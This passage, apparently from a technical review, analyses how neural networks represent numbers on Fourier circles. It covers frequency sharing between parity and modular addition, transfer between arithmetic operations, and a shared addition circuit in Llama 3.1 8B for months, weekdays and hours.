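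The next table lists this distance and each frequency's share of the even/odd pattern over all 149 numbers. The share matters at the input end, where the network must compute whether a and b are even.

| Frequency | Distance between 0 and 1 | Share of the even/odd pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.01% |
| 37 | 1.41 | 0.02% |
| 60 | 1.91 | 0.10% |
| 73 | 2.00 | 9.0% |
| 74 | 2.00 | 81.1% |

The labels favour high frequencies, but they give k = 74 practically no advantage over 73 and only a small one over 60. The inputs favour 74 over the next most favoured frequency by a factor of nine. So the labels could explain why parity's answers end up in one of addition's high-frequency planes. If parity's axis were at exactly 74 in every run, the labels would be a poor explanation and the parity of the inputs a much better one.

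The two explanations also predict different axes within the same plane. At k = 74, the point for 0 is (1.00, 0.00) and the point for 1 is (−1.00, 0.02), so the cosine axis separates the two labels. Even and odd numbers in general separate along the sine axis, as they do for P = 7. At P = 149, the axis that best separates the labels 0 and 1 is 88.8 degrees from the axis that best separates even and odd numbers. On the even-odd axis, the points for 0 and 1 are only 0.04 apart. Two tasks could therefore both use the top frequency but rely on almost perpendicular directions, which is another way Yudin's two descriptions could both be true.

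Yudin describes parity as one direction in the unembedding along which class c has the sign (−1)^c, but the meaning depends on which classes c covers. If c runs over all 149 classes, moving along that direction raises the score of every even class as much as that of 0, so the network needs another signal to keep 2, 4 and 148 from scoring as high as 0. If c is only ever 0 or 1, any direction that separates those two rows fits the description, and there's no particular reason to call it the top frequency.

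### How likely is the top frequency by chance?

If a network picked five key frequencies at random from the 74 available, with each equally likely, the top one would be among them in 5/74 of runs, or about 7%. With ten key frequencies, it would be 14%. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* supports the assumption that each is equally likely. It proves that, for operations in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, such as modular addition, each hidden unit is equally likely to end up with any of the nonconstant frequencies. The theorem applies to two-layer networks with squared activations, trained on the full table. Those networks tend to end up with every frequency, so the 7% applies only to networks with trained embeddings, which usually keep a handful.

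If all five of Yudin's addition rings included k = 74, the probability under this assumption would be about one in 700,000, which would rule out chance. But Yudin doesn't say that they all did, and the five runs are not quite independent, because they used the same data. The symmetry between frequencies holds on average over all possible training sets, but one particular selection of sums may favour some frequencies, and it would then favour them in every run. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* makes this plausible because it traces the growth of each frequency to statistics of the training examples.

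Parity examples could bias the choice of frequency in the same way. In the lottery that He and colleagues describe, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned comes to dominate each hidden unit. Parity generalises long before addition, and the top frequency, k = 74, suits it best, so that frequency might already be strong in the embedding by the time addition's circles form. That would produce a shared frequency, with parity learned first, as Yudin observed. But parity would then have given addition all or part of a circle, whereas according to Yudin it delays addition.

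A top frequency is not in itself a sign of parity. Yudin lists the main log frequencies of the division network, which was not trained on parity questions, as 11, 19, 25, 35, 44 and 48, and 48 is the highest possible for a cycle of 96. This case isn't directly comparable with addition modulo 149, because the frequencies of an even cycle aren't interchangeable.

### The controls that would decide

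Yudin reports only runs with all four tasks, one unembedding and an odd modulus. Changing these conditions one at a time, or renumbering the parity answers, would show where the sharing comes from.

| Change | If the parity of the inputs causes the sharing | If the labels cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out parity | addition uses the top frequency in about 7% of runs | the same |
| Number parity's answers 0 and 2 | the shared frequency stays at 74 | it moves to about 37 |
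| Give each task its own output matrix | the tasks still share the top frequency in the embedding | the sharing disappears |
| Use an even modulus, such as 150 | the tasks share one exact even/odd direction | the top frequency is still among the best |

Training the network without parity would test the claim about waiting, though it couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. If an unsolved parity task delays addition, addition should generalise much earlier than step 5,300. If learning parity speeds up addition, addition should take longer. If the lag only reflects how hard addition is for this network, removing parity should make little difference.

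The relabelling works because 0 and 2 are spaced very differently on the circles than 0 and 1 are. At k = 74, 0 and 2 are only 0.04 apart, while at k = 37 they are 2.00 apart. The arithmetic stays the same, so any move in parity's output axis would come from the labels. A variant would give parity two output classes outside the range 0 to 148. Addition's circles would have no points for those classes, so the labels would not favour any frequency.

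An even modulus, such as 150, would test whether the two tasks share the whole addition. Subtracting 150 doesn't change a sum's parity, so the network could finish the addition and read parity off the result, whereas at P = 149 the tasks can share only the earlier steps. This run would have to leave out division, because 150 isn't prime. It would also need the relabelling, because the labels 0 and 1 would still be farthest apart at the top frequency, now k = 75.

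Yudin reports none of these controls. Xu used separate output matrices, but not with parity. The addition networks listed by Nanda and colleagues are the closest thing to a run without parity, but they had smaller moduli and a different architecture, so we can't tell from them what Yudin's network would do without parity.

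## Do other networks trained on several operations reuse their frequencies?

Other researchers have trained a single small network on addition together with subtraction, multiplication or both. To compare their results with Yudin's claim, we need to distinguish two kinds of sharing. Two tasks share a frequency if both rely on circles with the same k. They share dimensions if their circles lie along the same directions in the embedding or the residual stream. A common direction at k = 74 would require both kinds of sharing.

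### When one kind of sharing implies the other

If two tasks use the numbers in the same order and share a frequency in the embedding, they also share a plane there. The Fourier expansion of an embedding table has exactly one cosine vector uₖ and one sine vector vₖ for each frequency k. If a network stored one circle of frequency 5 for addition and another for subtraction, their cosine vectors would add up to a single u₅ and their sine vectors to a single v₅, leaving one plane. Later layers can still copy that plane into different parts of the residual stream for different operations.

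Tasks that need the numbers in different orders can share dimensions without sharing frequencies. For multiplication, a network arranges the numbers by discrete logarithm, so frequency 5 is a different pattern there than in addition, but the two circles could still lie in the same plane.

Groups of numbers can also share frequencies without sharing dimensions, because different groups have different rows in the table. In the multiplication network of Chen and colleagues, the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 5 shared frequencies, but the groups do not all seem to occupy the same dimensions. For each group, fewer than 20% of the principal components explained over 95% of the variation, while random sets of numbers of the same size needed more. If every group lay in the same small subspace, the random sets would fit into it as well. This comparison doesn't measure how far apart the multiples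 of 3 and the multiples of 5 are.

### What transferred between operations

In the earliest of these studies, Furuta and colleagues reused frozen parts of trained networks and trained single networks on mixtures of operations. They also put frozen parts from networks trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication into networks learning more complicated expressions modulo 97. For each combination, they looked for the smallest share of the table that a network could train on and still generalise.

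| New task | From scratch | Embedding from addition | Middle layers from addition | Embedding from multiplication | Middle layers from multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% | failed | 30% |
| 2a + 3b | 40% | 30% | 30% | failed | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | failed | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | failed | failed | failed |
| a³ + ab | 90% | failed | failed | failed | failed |

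In the first three rows, the embeddings helped when they ordered the numbers in a way that suited the task. Addition's embedding worked for 2a + b but not for ab + b, which equals (a + 1) × b and so requires logs. Multiplication's embedding did the opposite, though it helped only a little with ab + b, perhaps because it provides the log of a and the task requires the log of a + 1. The middle layers from either operation worked for all three tasks, as expected of layers that add angles.

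The middle layers trained on subtraction again did badly on most tasks. They needed 70% of the table for 2a + b and failed on 2a + 3b, but they learned (a + b)² + a + b from 30%. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained networks on the same three basic operations with learned position markers, which let a network tell (a, b) from (b, a). Repeating the transfer test on such networks would show whether the lack of position markers caused subtraction's poor results.

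With a frozen embedding, the new task has to use another task's circles. Success therefore shows that the two tasks can share an embedding, but not that they would share one if the embedding were trainable. It also doesn't show that they use the same frequencies. For 2a + b, the angle for a must turn twice as fast as the angle for b, so the network needs frequencies k and 2k. Only 37% of random sets of five frequencies out of the 48 available contain such a pair. With the other sets, the later layers would have to double an angle, as the Pizza algorithm does.

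### Which mixtures generalised together

A network trained on several operations at once can reuse the same frequencies or use different ones for each operation. When Furuta and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, 30% of each operation's table was not enough for it to learn all three, although 30% had been enough for each operation alone. When trained on more of each table, the network learned all three, multiplication most slowly.

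Its embedding had a few strong frequencies, like that of an addition network, and raised cosines at all the others, like that of a multiplication network. We'd expect this from a table with both ordinary circles and log circles, since a log circle spreads over all the ordinary frequencies. The logits for addition and subtraction showed the same pattern of frequencies. Furuta and colleagues concluded that the two operations can use the same representation, even though networks trained on only one of them had looked quite different.

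This is evidence that addition and subtraction share frequencies, though it rests on comparing plots by eye. The plots can't show whether addition and multiplication share dimensions, because they show each frequency's total strength over all 128 dimensions of the embedding.

They also mixed easy expressions with hard ones:

| Mixture | Effect on the harder task |
|---|---|
| a + b with ab + b | generalised more easily |
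| a² + b² and (a + b)² with a² + ab + b² | generalised more easily |
| (a + b)³ with a³ + ab | more accurate, but levelled off |
| (a + b)³ with a³ + ab² + b | more accurate, but levelled off |

Furuta and colleagues infer from the second row that the three quadratic expressions need the same representation. Faster learning alone doesn't show this, because the tasks could also have helped one another through the middle layers, which transfer between operations even when their embeddings don't.

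Learning a second operation after the first can be harder than learning them together. In Castellon and Biswas's *Biregular Sparse Initialization Shifts the Rate and Shape of Compositional Escape*, a two-layer transformer that had already learned addition typically got stuck at about 43% accuracy on unseen examples after multiplication was introduced. The architecture can do better, since 11 of 15 runs that started with a particular sparse pattern of connections reached at least 95%.

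Operations from the same family seem easier for one network to learn together. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a two-layer transformer learned ten rules of the form ra + sb modulo 127, with a token indicating which rule to apply, and a four-layer version learned twenty. The comparison is loose because the two-layer network was 1,024 dimensions wide and trained on all its rules at once. We can't tell from either result which frequencies or dimensions the tasks used.

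### Shared spectra and entangled dimensions

In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani report that networks trained on addition and subtraction use the same Fourier spectrum for both. They also report that networks trained on addition and multiplication entangle the two operations' spectra in the same embedding dimensions, and that this makes it harder to intervene on one task alone.

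To fix this, they penalized the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and unembedding. The penalty grows with the absolute value of each coefficient, whereas weight decay grows with the square, so the penalty pushes small coefficients all the way to zero. It made training up to three times as fast. Applying it to groups of embedding dimensions separated the spectra of the different tasks. Ordinary training therefore produces the entanglement, and a change in training can undo it.

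The finding about addition and subtraction needs careful interpretation because both tasks use the same embedding table, which has only one spectrum. For addition and multiplication, the order of the numbers around a circle indicates which task uses it. Addition and subtraction use the same order, so the table alone doesn't show which of them uses a given frequency, such as 8. Deleting that frequency from the table and measuring the damage to each task separately would show which tasks use it.

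The finding about addition and multiplication depends on what counts as a dimension. If a dimension is one of the embedding's stored coordinates, some entanglement is normal. For example, in a space with four coordinates, addition's circle could lie in the plane spanned by (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and multiplication's in the plane spanned by (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Each circle uses all four coordinates equally, yet the two planes are perpendicular. Deleting any coordinate would damage both tasks, but deleting addition's plane would leave multiplication's circle intact.

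If "dimensions" means planes, entanglement is a stronger finding, but the measurement can exaggerate it. Suppose an embedding for P = 97 contains one ordinary circle and one log circle of the same size, in perpendicular planes. The log circle spreads over all ordinary frequencies, so some of it leaks into the vectors uₖ and vₖ that the ordinary Fourier transform returns. At each frequency, the leak goes entirely into one of the two vectors and has a length of 2/√97, or 0.20, relative to the circle's own vectors. The measured plane for addition then appears to tilt about 11 degrees towards the plane for multiplication. With four log circles, the apparent tilt could reach 22 degrees. Fitting the ordinary and log waves together removes the error.

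### Addition and subtraction modulo 79

A student project from 2026 seems to contradict the finding that addition and subtraction share a spectrum. The student adapted the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues to learn both operations modulo 79, with a token indicating which to perform. All three runs exceeded 99% accuracy on unseen examples after about 18,000 passes through the data. The student measured how strongly the logits followed cos(w(a + b − c)) for addition and cos(w(a − b − c)) for subtraction. Addition relied mainly on frequency 28 and subtraction mainly on frequency 8. The student suggested that the two tasks might use different pathways.

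Both tasks were in the same network, so random seeds don't explain why their leading frequencies differ. The seed determines which particular frequencies appear, as it does in single-task networks for addition and, as Nguyen found, for multiplication. Another run would probably not give 28 and 8 again, and we don't know whether the two tasks' leading frequencies would still differ.

One mismatch between two tasks' leading frequencies is only weak evidence that the tasks don't share frequencies. If both tasks used the same five frequencies but ranked them independently and at random, their leading frequencies would still differ in four runs out of five. If each task instead picked its leading frequency at random from all 39, they would differ in 38 runs out of 39. The leading frequency may not be essential, either. The recurrent network in Rangamani (2025), *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure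 in Recurrent Networks*, could still add after losing any single frequency.

The student also measured oddly low coefficients for subtraction at every frequency, although the network subtracted correctly. The coefficients for all 39 frequencies add up to the average lead of the right answer's logit over the mean logit of all 79 answers. That lead must be at least 8.8 for the right answer to have a probability of 99%. If no coefficient is large, then either many frequencies contribute, the network gives the right answer a lower probability, or the calculation contains a mistake.

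Independent evidence supports the first possibility. In networks trained on a single operation, Furuta and colleagues removed everything from the logits except the key frequencies. The addition network's loss halved, from 0.00000010 to 0.00000005, but the subtraction network's rose from 0.00000013 to 0.71. Subtraction thus relied on frequencies that looked too weak to matter, as well as on parts of the logits outside the Fourier terms. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) reports a related difference, with the main weight changes during training centred on one frequency for addition and about three for subtraction. If subtraction uses many frequencies, identifying 8 as its main one does little to show whether it shares the others with addition.

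The training set-up could also contribute to the difference. Dalal and colleagues introduce a penalty on every additional frequency, which encourages a network to use one set for both tasks. Weight decay penalizes a weak extra frequency very little. But the two results may not conflict, because Dalal and colleagues examined embeddings, while the student examined logits separately for each task. A network could keep one set of circles in its embedding and then amplify frequency 28 when adding and frequency 8 when subtracting.

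The student's result is a reason to measure logits separately for each task, but it can't settle whether the spectra differ. The internal analysis covers only one network. The student also tried the ablation measures of Nanda and colleagues but could not get meaningful values from the mixed data, so no intervention confirms that either task depended on its leading frequency.

### What the group relation predicts

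Addition and subtraction belong to the same group, meaning here that both combine numbers by moving around the same circles. Subtraction only reverses one angle, so the two can use the same frequencies and planes. Weight decay should favour this sharing, because a second set of circles would add unnecessary weight to the embedding. Multiplication and division should be able to share log frequencies in the same way.

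Two operations based on the same group won't necessarily share frequencies. The rule 2a + b uses the same circles as addition, but it needs frequencies in pairs, k and 2k, and nothing about addition favors such pairs. A network trained on both might keep extra frequencies for 2a + b or double the angles in its later layers.

The group relation between addition and multiplication predicts that they put the numbers in different orders, but it doesn't predict which dimensions they use. A network with five ordinary circles and four log circles needs only 18 dimensions to keep them all perpendicular, and the embedding used by Furuta and colleagues has 128. If Dalal and colleagues' networks put both operations in the same planes, lack of space is probably not the reason.

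The data match these predictions about frequencies. Furuta and colleagues and Dalal and colleagues both found that addition and subtraction use the same frequencies, and the student's result is compatible with that. In both studies, addition and multiplication needed different orders, as addition and division did in Yudin's four-task network. There is much less evidence about dimensions, and it comes mainly from Dalal and colleagues.

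Parity also uses the ordinary order, so if addition and parity both use the frequency k = 74 in the token embeddings of Yudin's network, they must use the same plane.

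## Do large language models use one addition circuit for many tasks?

Small networks learn arithmetic from tables, with a modulus the experimenter chooses. Large language models also represent numbers as points on circles, even though they learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where numbers have no fixed modulus and many questions that require addition don't look like sums. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer language model from Meta, researchers have found a small group of neurons that adds numbers and also helps answer questions about months, weekdays and hours.

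### Circles that suit decimal numbers

Without a modulus P, we can't define a circle's frequency as the number of turns the angle makes as n goes from 0 to P. Researchers instead describe the circle by its period T, the amount n increases in one full turn. For P = 149, the highest frequency, 74, corresponds to a period of 149/74, or about 2.01. The number n is at the angle 2πn/T, so its position shows its remainder when divided by T. The periods that recur in language models are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100. On these six circles, 17 is at positions 1, 2, 7, 17, 17 and 17.

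In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it answered 99.74% of unseen sums correctly. They then translated each layer's output into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93, one feed-forward layer raised the scores of all even numbers, because 108 is even, while waves with long periods raised the scores of all numbers near 108. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with the sum's remainders after division by small numbers.

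The model learned the circles from general text rather than from the addition exercises. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same sums from random weights, it did not learn to represent remainders and was less accurate. When they gave it the number embeddings of a pre-trained model, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to 100%.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found circular representations of numbers in three models with no extra training on sums (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B). They describe each number by its positions on circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 plus its place on a straight line, and call this shape a helix. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on one sum and replaced the activation for the first number with the fitted helix point for a different number. This raised the logit of the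 answer that matched the new number by 7.21. Using the real activation for that number raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have this effect.

They conclude that all three models add by rotating the circles, as in the Clock algorithm, although they traced the individual components only in GPT-J. The helix also worked well for subtracting 23. For division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, it did worse than an equal number of principal components, so the models probably use something besides these circles.

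### What a peak in the spectrum leaves open

A network's number embeddings can have a strong wave of period 10 even when a linear probe can't read a number's last digit from them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. They found the same peaks in older word embeddings, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. They distinguish having these peaks from having embeddings that let a linear probe sort numbers by remainder.

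To compare the two, they trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, linear probes that classified numbers as even or odd scored 96 in a transformer and 95 in Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design. Probes for the last digit scored 85 and 78. In an LSTM, an older recurrent design, both probes stayed at chance, even though the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

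A one-dimensional version of the construction in their proof shows how this can happen. Each number from 0 to 999 can be written as n = 2m + r, where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. If the embedding is just r, a threshold separates even from odd perfectly. If it is r + m, the numbers 0 to 5 map to 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The period-2 component is exactly as strong as before, but even and odd numbers now overlap because the embedding varies much more among numbers with the same remainder than between the two remainders. No threshold classifies more than 50.1% of the numbers correctly.

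The peaks seem to depend on very little in the training text. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, while keeping each number's overall frequency the same. The peaks remained, but the probes' performance fell to chance.

They criticize Nanda and colleagues, among others, for inferring modular structure from a spectrum. This seems misplaced, because Nanda and colleagues also deleted frequencies and measured how much worse the model performed. The criticism is more serious for any claim that rests on a spectrum alone.

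### How well Llama counts months, weekdays and hours

Earlier research had found that language models also place the months and weekdays on their own circles, so a model might answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six steps round a circle of twelve. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked about months, weekdays and 24-hour time with offsets of up to two full cycles, and compared these tasks with ordinary addition of numbers from 1 to 100.

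| Task | Questions | Accuracy | Without wrapping | With wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Addition | 10,000 | 97.2% | – | – |

With offsets of at most one cycle, Llama answered 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most of its mistakes came when the answer passed the end of the cycle. If the model added on a circle of months, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. The difference suggests that the model first adds ordinary numbers and then has trouble converting a sum above 12 into a month.

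Llama did even worse when Feucht and colleagues asked it explicitly for (a + b) mod 7, 12 or 24 over the same range of sums. Llama is therefore unlikely to use a general procedure for taking remainders when it turns 14 into February. Yudin found a similar weakness in modular division, where Llama's accuracy was 56% at P = 5 and 3% at P = 97.

### Locating the sum

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains an interchange intervention, to find where the addition happens. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a quantity, such as the starting month. The method searches for a small set of perpendicular directions that contain this quantity and as little as possible of anything else.

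Suppose that the base question is "two months after April" and the source question is "six months after October". The method replaces the base activation h with

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh),

where h′ is the source activation and the columns of R are the chosen directions. Everything outside those directions stays as it was. If they contain the starting month, Llama should now answer with two months after October, which is December. Training adjusts R until the model gives the predicted answer as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

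For each task, they trained the directions on 3,584 pairs of questions that Llama answers correctly and tested them on 512 others. They looked at the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer. The results changed abruptly at the feed-forward part of layer 18. The table lists how often the intervention gave the predicted answer. The intervention used 8 directions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for the other tasks, out of 4,096 dimensions.

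| Task | First input, before the step | Offset or second input, before | Result, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the single feed-forward step, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points. The step therefore seems to combine the two inputs into a result in all four tasks.

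Ordinary addition fits the pattern least well because its two inputs were already hard to separate before the step. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has partly combined them by then. It could do so without losing information it needs, since a + b doesn't depend on which number comes first.

They also looked for the circles of months, weekdays and hours. At the token for the starting month, a probe found the circle of months in many layers. At the last token, they did not reliably find such a circle until layers 22 to 25, although the result was already present after layer 18. The search covered only the first five principal components, so it could have missed a faint circle, but it doesn't support the idea that layer 18 rotates the months.

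### Six months after August

The offset, six, reaches the last token around layer 15. August follows by layer 18, apparently through attention. By then, the model treats August as the number 8, and the feed-forward step adds 6 and 8 separately on each circle. The next table shows this addition. Its last three columns measure how closely other numbers match 14 on each circle, using the cosine of the angle between them. The number 14 itself would score 1 in every row, for a total of 6.

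| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum | 13 or 15 | 34 | 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Total | | | | 3.06 | 3.50 | 6.00 |

Later layers then turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues did not study how this happens, but the accuracy figures suggest that the model makes errors most often at this step.

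### Moving a sum from one task to another

If the model really computes 14 in the months task, we should be able to extract that 14 and use it in an ordinary sum. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the component that lies in the result directions of either task from each task to the other.

Researchers first copied the sum from "6+8=" into questions about months. When they did this at layer 18, the model answered "February" whatever the question was. In all three calendar and clock tasks, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy on sums of that size.

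In the other direction, they copied from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. Over 60% of the copies from months gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. No copy made the model answer with a month. The model also gave different answers for sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, so at layer 18 it represents the ordinary sum, before any wrapping.

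Copying also showed that Llama can compute the correct sum and still give the wrong answer. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its layer 18 activation into an addition prompt can produce 30, the correct sum. For the months questions that Llama answered incorrectly, 63% of the copies produced the correct sum.

Copying from "six months after August" raises the probability of 114 as well as that of 14. Feucht and colleagues point out that counting months never requires the hundreds. All six periods divide 100 (see the last column of the table above), so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle. A copy that contains only these circles can't distinguish 14 from 114, so something else in the activation must supply the hundreds.

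Weekdays copied into addition prompts came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In the steering experiments described next, counting Saturday as 0, and therefore Monday as 2, gave the best results. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for these numberings and call this part of their results messy. Because they chose each numbering to fit the data, the weekday figures are weaker evidence than those for months and hours.

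### Steering other tasks with probes from addition

Copying moves everything in the chosen directions, including anything that doesn't lie on a circle. To test the circles themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for each period. They then used the probes' directions to change the answers in the other tasks. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, they set the position on each circle to that of 6 and expected the answer to change from July to June.

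Averaged over all questions, the most likely answer followed the target in every task, even though the probes were trained only on addition. Results varied by question, however. Steering worked for most targets in "seven months after January" but largely failed in "three months after January".

The method also had to place the new position on each circle ten times as far from the centre as the original, well outside anything the model produces on its own. The result shows that these directions can affect the answer in all four tasks, but at natural strength they may contribute only part of what the later layers use. Goodfire, the interpretability company that employs several of the researchers, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its own account of the experiment, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

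The weekday experiment does not explain how Llama tracks the tens digit. It used only the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, on which 4 and 14 fall at the same points. With Monday as 1, a sum of 4 means Thursday and a sum of 14 means Sunday. Llama answers most weekday questions correctly, so it must get the tens digit from something other than these circles. The problem did not arise in steering because all the weekday targets were between 0 and 6.

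### The 28 neurons that add

Two tasks can use the same directions but compute their results with different neurons. Feucht and colleagues therefore searched the feed-forward part of layer 18 for neurons whose output lies largely in the result directions. Using a threshold set by eye, they found 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the hours neurons, and all of the months and weekdays neurons, were among the 28 for addition.

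They then set the 28 neurons to zero and, in a separate test, set all the others in that layer to zero. The figures for months, weekdays and hours cover offsets of up to one cycle. (The accuracies of the unaltered model differ slightly from those above.)

| Task | Unaltered | Only the 28 left | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
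| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Removing one small set of neurons lowered accuracy on all four tasks, which is the best evidence for a shared circuit. It also lowered accuracy on differently worded questions, such as one about the month a baby is due. But accuracy stayed well above chance in every case, so the model has other ways of reaching some of the answers. With the 28 neurons alone, most errors occurred when both numbers were large, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

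The neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. Neurons in the period-5 group, for example, respond to sums in a pattern that repeats every five numbers, and they write to the plane of the period-5 circle. The groups' output directions are perpendicular to one another. Two neurons with period 100 matter only for addition, the only task in which sums exceed 100.

Llama's feed-forward layers are well suited to combining angles. Each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. A single neuron can therefore multiply a function of the first input by a function of the second. In the hours task, one neuron of period 5 has a strong first reading when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and a strong second reading when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. By Feucht and colleagues' criterion,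 17 of the 28 neurons respond to a different input in each reading in this task. The other 11 respond to both inputs in both readings, as all 28 do in ordinary addition.

No single neuron computes the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons of each period add up to an arrow that points to the position of 22 on their circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a rival view from Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb in individual neurons instead of a definite algorithm. The two views are compatible here, because a neuron that responds to multiples of 5 combined with a certain kind of offset follows a rule of thumb, and a group of such neurons adds on a circle.

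### What parity contributes to a decimal sum

The circle of period 2 has two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, so one direction is enough to represent parity. The same is true of the highest frequency when the modulus is even.

Two of the 28 neurons write to this direction. One responds when an even and an odd number add up to an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers add up to an even sum. Within the result directions for addition, their output vectors are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.997, but the second neuron's activation is always negative, so the two push in opposite directions. Both take part in the months task as well as in addition.

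When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The table for 6 + 8 shows why we would expect this. With six equally strong circles, 14 scores 6 and the highest-scoring wrong answers below 100, such as 34, score 3.50. Without the circle of period 2, 14 scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 13 and 15, at 4.06, so the margin shrinks from 2.50 to 0.94. Goodfire also suggests that short periods exist to separate neighbouring numbers, because positions on the larger circles are imprecise, but treats the question as open.

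Because 10 is even, the last digit of a sum always has the same parity as the whole sum. The same is true of the remainder for any even modulus. Wrapping around the seven days of the week would flip the parity, because 7 is odd, but Llama uses its parity direction before it wraps.

A number's position on the period-10 circle also determines whether it is even, but even and odd numbers alternate around the circle, so no straight line separates them. A separate direction for parity makes it available to a linear map such as the unembedding.

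The parity of the other digits does depend on carries. In 36 + 59, the tens digits add up to 8, and the carried 1 makes that a 9. A model that writes a long sum one digit at a time can make a mistake at any carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers. They argue that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For example, if the digits to the right add up to 1.51 units of the current place, the carry is 1. Mistakes are most likely when the quantity is close to a whole number, and they usually make the digit wrong by one, which reverses its parity.

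The direction in Llama resembles the one Yudin claims for the four-task network, which represents parity and also serves addition. The evidence for Llama is better because it includes the neurons that write to the direction and the effect of removing them. But parity is only an intermediate result there. None of the four tasks is to decide whether a number is even, so the experiment doesn't show that a parity task and an addition task share a direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark did test GPT-J on such a task, *a* mod 2. Inserting the fitted helix for *a* raised the logit of the right answer by 1.11, slightly more than the 0.98 from the real activation. The representation of numbers that GPT-J uses for addition therefore also serves parity tasks, although this test didn't isolate the part with period 2.

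### Does Llama keep several copies of the sum?

Yudin repeated part of the Llama experiments with independently written code and found the same six periods at layer 18. Steering gave the intended answer in 60% of cases for addition, 55% for weekdays and 65% for months, compared with 4%, 14% and 8% by chance. Yudin also reports about 45% for weekdays at the published strength, without explaining the difference. Half that strength worked better, with 65% for weekdays and 79% for months. This is useful confirmation from outside the original group, but it concerns the same model, and the results still depend on unnaturally strong steering.

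Yudin then deleted the twelve probe directions (a sine and a cosine for each period) from layer 18. Accuracy fell only from 69% to 67% for weekdays, from 66% to 62% for months and from 92% to 86% for addition. New probes could still find the waves in what remained, and Yudin had to remove about 36 dimensions before they failed. Yudin concludes that the model stores several copies of the sum.

A single copy could produce the same result. Suppose a network writes parity once, along the direction (1, 1), and the second coordinate also contains unrelated variation. The best probe then reads almost entirely from the first coordinate. If we delete that coordinate, a new probe can still find parity in the second, though less clearly. Training a probe finds the direction from which parity is easiest to read, which may not be the direction along which the network writes it.

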